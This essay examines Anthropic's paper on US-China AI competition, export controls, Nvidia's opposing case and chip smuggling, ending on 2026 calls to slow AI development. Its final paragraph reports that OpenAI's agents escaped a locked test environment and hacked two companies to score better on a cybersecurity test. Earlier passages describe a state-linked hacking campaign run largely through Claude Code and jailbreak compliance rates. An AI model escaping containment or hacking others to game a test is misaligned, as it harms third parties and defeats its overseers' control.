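The date had not come any closer, but a slip of about a year is small for a forecast of this kind, and systems that "have arrived" by 2028 could have arrived in 2027. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra was more cautious in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025. He expected transformative capabilities within three years, but told listeners to "discount this in a healthy way" and argued that a probability of 60% or 70% would still have large implications for strategy. His argument is better than the paper's, which gives no probability.

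Ding's objection to the third premise is more fundamental. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change how militaries worked, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become very short, for its claim about "weeks, not years". Ding answers that there is a lot of evidence that AI's role in drones there has been overhyped.

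A reader who admired Ding's book commented on his post that Ding had, apart from one sentence, dismissed the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The reader has a point. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained only six points a year. Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI, because a technology like electricity could not design its own successor.

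But faster progress in the laboratory doesn't guarantee faster adoption. Ding gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs. An army would find that kind of reorganization much harder.

Cyber operations best support Anthropic's premise, because an attacker can use a new model without building anything or retraining thousands of people. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's statement to a Senate subcommittee, describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical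 work. In defense, the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

So "weeks" is believable for hacking but much less so for drone swarms or logistics. The 2025 campaign also complicates the case for chip controls. The hackers used Claude, an American model, so they did not need Chinese chips or a near-frontier Chinese model. Stopping them would have required better control over who could use Claude.

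Anthropic also says that if a Chinese developer had built something like Mythos Preview before an American one, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes that this has "some validity", since Chinese rules require certain companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state. But the rules are vague about who must report what, and he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

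The disagreement over timing also affects the case for chip controls. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and their drawbacks grow, including the risk that they speed up China's own chip industry. Those drawbacks matter little if the date is 2028.

### How large is the compute advantage?

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He multiplied the performance of each company's announced chips by the number he expected the company to make.

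McGuire got 4% by deliberately assuming that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his central estimate. In his central case, Huawei would produce under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1% in 2027. Anthropic presents something close to an upper limit as a plain forecast. The slip makes Huawei look stronger than McGuire expected, which if anything weakens Anthropic's argument that China can't replace American chips.

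Epoch AI separately published a similar estimate in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It calculates that Nvidia's chips will provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and Huawei's as much as 880,000. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extreme end of Epoch's uncertainty range. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

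These comparisons count the calculations a chip can theoretically perform. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips do worse in practice because their software is less mature. But for tasks limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, which include much of the work of answering users, Huawei's best chip may offer about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's.

The 4% figure is accurate, but it compares the output of two companies. It does not measure the compute available to Chinese developers, who also buy some American chips legally, get others through smugglers and rent more abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

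Estimates of total compute show a much smaller American advantage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the US would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead in number and a larger one in computing power. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15% and expects little change through 2027. It gives another 10% to the rest of the world, which leaves the US with about 75%, or five times China's share.

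Nobody knows these totals precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents two estimates that their authors trust only to within a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and rented compute. Even so, an official who takes the 4% figure to mean that the US has 25 times as much usable compute as China would probably be badly mistaken.

The paper's other compute figure is a forecast that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightens its restrictions. Anthropic attributes the forecast to "one study" but doesn't name the study in the text, or state which year it covers or how much smuggling it allows for.

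Those assumptions make a large difference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, published in December 2025 by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, compares the two countries' shares of the compute produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. If the US allowed unlimited sales of the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's previous generation, its advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. An 11-fold lead is plausible somewhere between these cases, but that figure is a prediction of what Anthropic's preferred policy would achieve, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the present.

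### How far behind are Chinese models?

Anthropic says that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead and admits that the estimates are uncertain. This is the paper's most cautious estimate, and independent evidence supports it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chan, the Brookings specialist who doubts that China is racing toward AGI, told a House committee in April that China's top models were behind by several months or more.

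Moonshot AI released a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on July 16, after the paper came out. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability together and found it significantly below that of the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed, so this is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the top American and Chinese models as nearly level, with a difference of 2.7%.

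A 2.7% gap and an eight-month gap can both be right. Stanford HAI (2026) reports scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's scored 1,449. The scores work like chess ratings, so a difference of that size means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. That is a small advantage in everyday conversation, but it doesn't show how the models compare on hard programming or hacking, where the government tests found a clearer difference.

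The claim that policy could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months has much less support. Under the chip controls in force since October 2022, the lead has nearly always been shorter than 12 months. A 24-month lead would be far longer than any Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Anthropic argues that China has kept up through smuggling, rented compute and distillation, and that closing these routes would allow the American advantage in chips to produce a longer lead. This is possible, and it fits Chhabra's 18-month estimate, but that estimate also comes from Anthropic, and the paper contains no calculation of how many months each measure would add.

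Anthropic has one good reason to expect the future to differ from the past. As AI does more of the research that produces new models, a country with more compute can run more experiments and use better models to design the next ones. Its lead might then grow even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same. This argument depends on AI speeding up its own development, the possibility that the reader accused Ding of neglecting.

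### Are there only two futures?

Ding shares Anthropic's worry about surveillance, but he disputes that China keeping pace in AI would cause authoritarian repression to spread around the world. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that a technology doesn't determine how a country is governed. They see the same mistake in the old American belief that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran.

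Anthropic can reply that AI, unlike the internet, could do the work of the police, censors and informers that dictators have always needed. Those people may refuse orders or change sides, so replacing them with AI would remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny.

AI-enabled repression in China is a serious concern, but it is a weaker argument for a 12-to-24-month lead than Anthropic suggests. The paper's main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data for years without anything like today's frontier models. A government that wants to watch its own citizens can do so with a model a year or two old. The lead would delay the more advanced forms of repression, but Anthropic doesn't explain what would prevent them after that. Anthropic also says little about what an elected government might do with the same tools.

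Ding's complaint that the paper offers only two futures is partly unfair, since Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and says they illustrate the effects of policy. But much of the paper's persuasive force comes from the choice of scenarios. In both, the size of the American lead depends on whether Washington follows Anthropic's advice. Anthropic could also have described a 2028 in which the US tightens its controls and China stays seven months behind anyway, or one in which controls stay as they are and America pulls ahead because its companies have far more money. Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two countries to slow down, although Amodei publicly favored a slowdown four months later.

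The scenarios also assume separate American and Chinese systems, each complete from chips to applications. Ding thinks this is fanciful. Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been further trained to remove the censorship. Chinese developers train largely on American chips. Anthropic would presumably answer that it wants to end this dependence, but it has less to say about American companies that build on Chinese models.

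The second scenario also assumes that China would put AI to use faster than the US if their models were nearly equal. Ding finds the opposite. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, despite strong suppliers such as Alibaba, and he argues that China also lags in sharing technology between civilian and military users. The best counterargument is in Chhabra's Senate statement. China's manufacturing and defense base is more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large, so it might gain more from AI in factories even if its offices adopt software slowly. Neither Ding's figures on cloud computing nor Chhabra's on industrial capacity measure the adoption of AI itself.

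### Cooperation from a position of strength

The last premise lets Anthropic present a more competitive policy as a safer one. The company gives good evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When overtly malicious requests were worded to get around safeguards, using a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model once it is public.

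But weak safeguards in China don't show that a longer American lead would strengthen them. The paper gives no example of a country that accepted safety limits because it was far behind. A government a year or two behind might welcome an agreement that also slowed the leader, or it might suspect that the leader wanted to lock in its advantage. Ding adds that harsher chip controls will make cooperation harder, especially if the two sides want to verify an agreement through features built into the chips. He accepts that the controls may be justified anyway, but objects that Anthropic never mentions this drawback.

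He also doubts that close competition always makes developers less careful, and cites a formal model in which the effect depends on how capable the competitors are. Anthropic's view is more intuitive, since a company that fears being overtaken next month has a reason to shorten its tests. Even so, a long lead helps safety only if the leaders use the extra time for it, and American companies would still be competing with each other. In the paper, Anthropic does not commit to testing for longer or releasing models more slowly once the lead is secure, nor does it ask other American developers to do so.

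### Who would pay for the recommendations

Nearly everything Anthropic recommends would help it commercially, and other companies would bear most of the cost. The entries below are inferences from each company's business. The last row comes from Chhabra's Senate statement, in which Anthropic asked the government to consider keeping all AI companies' frontier models from companies headquartered in China. The 2028 paper also includes "restrict model access" in the heading of its second recommendation, but it doesn't specify how far the restrictions should go.

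| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | What Anthropic would gain | What it might cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling and close foreign data centers to Chinese developers | Nvidia and other chipmakers; cloud companies; Chinese developers | Weaker Chinese rivals; perhaps more chips for American buyers | Higher costs at its cloud suppliers |
| Tighten controls on chipmaking machines and servicing | Toolmakers in the US, Europe and Japan; Chinese chipmakers | Weaker Chinese rivals for longer | Very little |
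| Punish distillation | Chinese developers; perhaps American researchers who train on model outputs | Protection for its main product | Spending on detection |
| Promote American AI abroad | Chinese competitors; taxpayers, if the government subsidizes sales | More foreign customers | Very little |
| Bar all American developers from selling to Chinese companies | OpenAI, Google and other rivals | An end to the disadvantage of its own ban | Little, since it already bans them |

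The cost is clearest for cloud companies. Current law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that it may not buy. A bill before Congress would treat such access as an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that if the Commerce Department then issued rules, cloud companies would have to verify who their customers and end users were. Carnegie also gives arguments for leaving access open, including market share for American cloud services and insight into what Chinese technology companies are doing. The 2028 paper doesn't discuss these benefits.

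Limiting chip sales to China could give Anthropic more chips as well as weaker rivals. IFP points out that when supplies are short, every older chip Nvidia makes for China competes for memory and packaging with the newer chips it makes for the US and its allies. Chhabra was open about another commercial effect in his interview with ChinaTalk, saying that American hardware shouldn't power Chinese data centers that compete with American companies around the world.

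On distillation, Ding cites a warning by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Anthropic's broad language could harm AI development inside the US. He also finds it odd that Anthropic complains about copying when it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated about half a million books. His criticism of Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether Chinese companies copied Claude or how much they gained.

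### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position. Claude was already unavailable in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on September 4, 2025, barred sales to any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region. Anthropic was the first US AI company to limit sales in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

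An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", Semafor reported. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing the loss as several hundred million dollars. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so if the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss was about 4% or 5% of sales. The eventual cost could be far larger, because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold over the following year and its Chinese-owned customers might have increased their spending too.

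Outsiders can't check any of these figures, and there are reasons to think the loss was smaller. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on the AI industry in China, told the news agency AFP that the immediate effect "may be modest", because American companies already faced barriers there and Chinese groups were choosing local models (Daily Tribune, 2025). Some banned customers also seem to have stayed. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had kept using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was increasing its efforts to detect them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that updated rules on location and ownership took effect on November 12, and that users gave mixed accounts of how strictly Anthropic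 applied them.

A *statement against interest* is a claim or proposal that would hurt its author if others believed or adopted it. Such statements usually deserve extra weight, and an action that has already cost money deserves more. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". The qualifier "near-term" is important, because a company that wanted only to protect its technology might have banned the same customers. They included parents of rival AI developers, and Anthropic's own announcement lists distillation and competition with American companies among the reasons for the ban.

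The ban is still decent evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China. The Decoder reported that an executive admitted some of the lost business would go to competitors, and a company concerned only with profit would have hesitated to lose customers to OpenAI. The ban is weaker evidence that the policy works, since people can sincerely believe in a policy that doesn't. If Congress required every American developer to adopt the same ban, Anthropic's rivals would lose those customers too.

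### What the paper leaves out

Anthropic says that it wrote the paper, names its own model as evidence of how fast AI is advancing, and lists itself among the companies that have condemned distillation. But it doesn't say that it would profit if governments followed its advice. It doesn't mention that it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to cut, that it needs scarce chips itself, or that it sells to the national security agencies whose adoption of AI it wants to speed up.

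The paper also omits the 2025 ban, which is the best evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Chhabra had described the ban at length to the Senate five months earlier, so the company knew it was a useful argument. A short paragraph giving both the cost of the ban and the gains from the recommendations would have let readers judge for themselves. The omission probably misled few of Washington's experts, since most of them know what Anthropic sells, but the paper was released to the public, which includes people who don't.

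Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI and once advised the head of the Federal Communications Commission, criticized the paper from the right. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, he calls it "self-serving" and accuses Anthropic of using a real danger from China to justify rules that would protect its market position. He notes that the paper ranks the intelligence of models above their adoption and distribution, which suits a company that sells some of the most capable closed models. He argues that most businesses would accept 80% of the capability at 20% of the price, so China could win customers without reaching the frontier.

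Leamer's point about rankings is good, although Anthropic also says that intelligence alone is not enough and describes the same threat from cheap Chinese models in its second scenario. His larger accusation, that Anthropic wants to build a strict safety regime at home and then negotiate with China, fits the paper less well. None of the three recommendations would require American developers to test their models or report to the government, though Anthropic has asked for such rules elsewhere. Leamer also reads the warning about Chinese open-weight models as a plan to restrict open models in general, but the paper contains no such proposal.

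Leamer accepts much of what Anthropic recommends. He supports stronger enforcement against smuggling and foreign data-center workarounds, and "absolutely" wants to defend American models from distillation. But he argues that these measures can't replace a strategy for spreading American AI around the world, and that closing off markets could push other countries toward Chinese technology. The page doesn't say who funds Build American AI, so its readers can't judge Leamer's interests any better than readers of Anthropic's paper can judge the company's.

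Ding's criticism is mostly about evidence, but he too thinks that Anthropic benefits from creating a sense of emergency. He expected more public debate about the paper and suggests there was little partly because many of the people best qualified to criticize it now work for Anthropic or hope to. They include several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, among them Chhabra. Ding doesn't say how many such people there are, and experts may have stayed quiet because they agreed with the paper. He also has his own interest, since the main thesis of his book is that new technologies spread slowly.

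## Nvidia's case for selling AI chips to China

Nvidia, which would bear much of the cost of the export controls Anthropic recommends, also claims to be defending American leadership. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition". He added in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

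Much of Nvidia's argument is about software. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools Nvidia makes for its own hardware, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and money. A Chinese developer that starts with Nvidia will therefore probably buy from Nvidia again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same point in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

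*Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang argued against a ban before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in the spring of 2025. He argued that if Washington bans the sales, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei instead, giving it customers it didn't have to compete for. Huawei can then use the revenue to develop better chips and sell them in other countries. Huang warned that Huawei was already expanding into third countries.

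The last part of the argument is that losing customers could slow chipmakers' research, because they pay for new designs out of current sales. In January 2025 Nvidia said that the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world, would undermine "the innovation that has kept the U.S. ahead" and do nothing for American security. Like Anthropic's 2028 paper, Nvidia's statement didn't mention how much money the company had at stake.

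### Bans, licenses and revenue

The US has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025), so Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 there too. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Together these sales would have made up about 15% of its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and supplies it no longer had a use for.

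President Trump soon reversed course. In August 2025 the government granted some H20 licenses, and Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received a 25% share. These terms gave the government a conflict of interest of its own, since it would earn money by approving sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

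In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for exporting advanced chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the revised policy, exports to China could not take foundry capacity away from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount US customers received, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

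Very few sales followed. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the H20 licenses. In February 2026 it received a license to sell small amounts of the H200, but it had earned nothing from those sales by the time of its annual report. Nvidia (2026) told investors that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes both models, made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Beijing was partly responsible, because in the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

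Nvidia's accounts don't support the argument about research, because the company was not short of money for it. In that July quarter, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier, and $19.7 billion on buying back its own shares. If China had bought another $7.1 billion of chips, about what it would have bought in early 2025, and Nvidia had put its usual 7.4% of revenue into research, its research spending would have risen by about half a billion dollars. The argument is probably stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines, some of which depend much more on Chinese customers.

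Nvidia still has a strong commercial reason to want the Chinese market back. Huang said in 2025 that it could be worth about $50 billion a year. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no data center compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Any such revenue would add to the forecast.

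### The dispute over smuggling

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, published on April 30, 2025, asked the Trump administration to keep the diffusion rule and tighten it. The rule let buyers in middle-tier countries get the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the existing one. It said there were documented smuggling cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others with live lobsters.

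An Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) describes how both stories had appeared in the technology press. Hong Kong authorities had reportedly stopped a shipment of 70 graphics cards with the lobsters, and a woman had tried to get about 200 CPUs past customs under a false belly. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and neither haul would have been much use for training a frontier model. Nvidia was right that these anecdotes were weak evidence about AI chips, but it didn't answer the far more important claim about cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

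Federal prosecutors soon supplied better evidence. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over shipments of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, on the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

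The largest known question concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. McGuire (2026) summarizes its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times. In late 2023, the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a commitment from Alibaba, received billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

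Huang told the Senate that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. In June 2025, within about two months of mocking Anthropic's account of smuggling, Nvidia put Megaspeed, a major customer, on a "no-sell" list. Nvidia had much better information than Anthropic about where its chips went, but it used its reply to make the problem look silly. However, the spokesperson may not have known about Megaspeed, and Nvidia had ridiculed only the anecdotes.

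Even after June 2025, Megaspeed continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests that one may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, since US rules don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. In August 2025, Nvidia assured investors that 99% of its controlled data center revenue billed to Singapore came from customers based in the US, Fortune reported. The gap in the rules weakens that assurance, because a customer's American address is little evidence of who owns it or who ends up with the chips.

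At the Senate hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. NPR describes this as his first public acknowledgment of something he had long denied. The admission deserves more weight than his earlier denials because it hurts Nvidia's case for looser rules. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. In his written statement, he said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", which leaves open whether Nvidia should have noticed diversion that it missed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

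Two days earlier, Huang had answered House investigators' questions for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The count proves little, because lawyers often advise witnesses to answer this way.

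Lawmakers also asked about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom he had an undisclosed relationship. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Such a relationship can be a conflict of interest, just as profit can, and officials listening to his advice on China couldn't take it into account.

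McGuire, who supports tighter controls, thinks the hearings failed at their main task of finding out how many chips had gone to China. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for about a million H100s, each of which uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling has supplied China with about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

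### Chips in data centers outside China

Chinese companies also rented American chips in places such as Malaysia, which was generally legal until November 2026. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, which took effect on November 19 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a license for any data center that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports the threshold as 12 million units of a technical measure. That is roughly 750 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model.

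Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US. This brings back part of the idea behind the diffusion rule, which the government formally scrapped at the same time. In January 2025, Nvidia said that worldwide limits were only "cloaked in the guise" of a measure against China. The Megaspeed case has made that claim much harder to defend, because limits on third countries would have applied to a company in Singapore. The diffusion rule might still have been too broad, since it also restricted many countries with no record of diversion.

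Abandoning the diffusion rule also left exporters unsure whether the 2023 license requirement still covered Chinese companies' operations abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This unusual origin may mean that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to write the rule.

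### Do the controls slow China down or help Huawei?

Leaks in the export controls make it hard to test either company's predictions. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, but they have used many of the chips that the controls were meant to deny them, so nobody has seen how they would do without them.

There is reasonable evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI developers somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic says the restrictions force Chinese developers to use two to four times as much power to get similar results. Their agreement strengthens the evidence because Liang would benefit from looser controls and Anthropic from tighter ones. Smuggling is also evidence, since people would be unlikely to risk prison to get Nvidia's chips into China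 if Huawei's were a good substitute.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones, though he thought linking many of them together could make up for it. Ren might want Washington to underestimate Huawei, but he also wants customers to buy its chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly judged that Huawei was at least one or two generations behind and could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

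Nvidia is right that the controls increase demand for Chinese chips. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, grew more than 40-fold from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. Huawei's small output doesn't disprove Nvidia's claim, because Huawei might have sold even less if it had to compete with Nvidia.

But Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips, not finding buyers for them. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. While those limits last, more customers will help Huawei only slowly, although higher profits can fund work to overcome them. The protected market that Nvidia warns about would therefore be much more dangerous if the US banned chip sales but let China buy the machines. Congress is moving towards tighter controls on the machines, and McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which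 would ban the export of another class of advanced lithography machines to China.

China's behavior also weakens Nvidia's argument. Beijing was promoting Chinese chips years before the 2022 controls, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it. Beijing seems to want a protected market whatever the US does. Nvidia could reply that Washington taught China not to depend on American suppliers, and the US policy reversals in 2025 partly support that reply. But resuming sales now would not necessarily restore the old dependence.

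The evidence that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run is stronger than the evidence that they have produced a serious competitor to Nvidia. That could change over ten years. The November rule may provide a better test. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers could respond by training their models at home and using foreign data centers mainly to run them. If they do, and enforcement improves, they will depend more on Huawei, and it should become clearer how much that hinders them.

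### The same aim, with opposite advice

Nvidia and Anthropic both want the United States to lead in AI, but they measure leadership differently. Nvidia wants the world to run on American chips, so it can count a Chinese model trained on its hardware as partly an American success. Anthropic would see the same model as a threat, because it defines leadership as having the most capable models. Each company has chosen the measure that fits what it sells. Officials have to decide which kind of leadership matters more for security before they can conclude much from the companies' evidence.

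They do agree on some points. Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This would cost Nvidia little while American customers buy nearly everything it can make. But it is an awkward position for a company that also plays down the danger of selling to China, because there would be no reason to insist that America have the most compute if compute didn't matter much to national power.

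Each company's position is predictable from its business interests. Either could still be sincere and right, but their confidence is very weak evidence, since both would probably sound equally confident if they were wrong. Nvidia's record on smuggling is more informative. The company was badly wrong about smuggling despite having unusually good information, which is a reason to want independent checks on its other assurances about where its chips go.

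Nvidia's investments give it some reason to want the export controls it opposes, because it now profits when American AI developers do well against Chinese ones. In November 2025, six months after accusing Anthropic of manipulating regulators, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI. It gained $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the first half of its 2027 financial year, mostly on paper, and competition regulators in several countries have asked about its stakes in companies that develop AI models, according to Nvidia (2026).

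The investment doesn't seem to have changed either company's advice. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, even though Nvidia was a new investor in Anthropic and an important supplier. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, including many of the leading Chinese ones. In his Senate statement, Huang also defended open models as important to America's "freedom to innovate", but did not mention the purchase.

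## AI company leaders' calls in 2026 to slow AI development

In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought that slowing AI development was essentially impossible. He believed that AI might threaten human existence, but that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. Puel (2026) describes this as a reversal in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, which introduces a French translation of Amodei's new essay.

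Calling for a slowdown appears to go against an AI company's own interests. Whether it does depends on the details of what the companies proposed and on how much they had already given up.

### The July breach and the employees' letter

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

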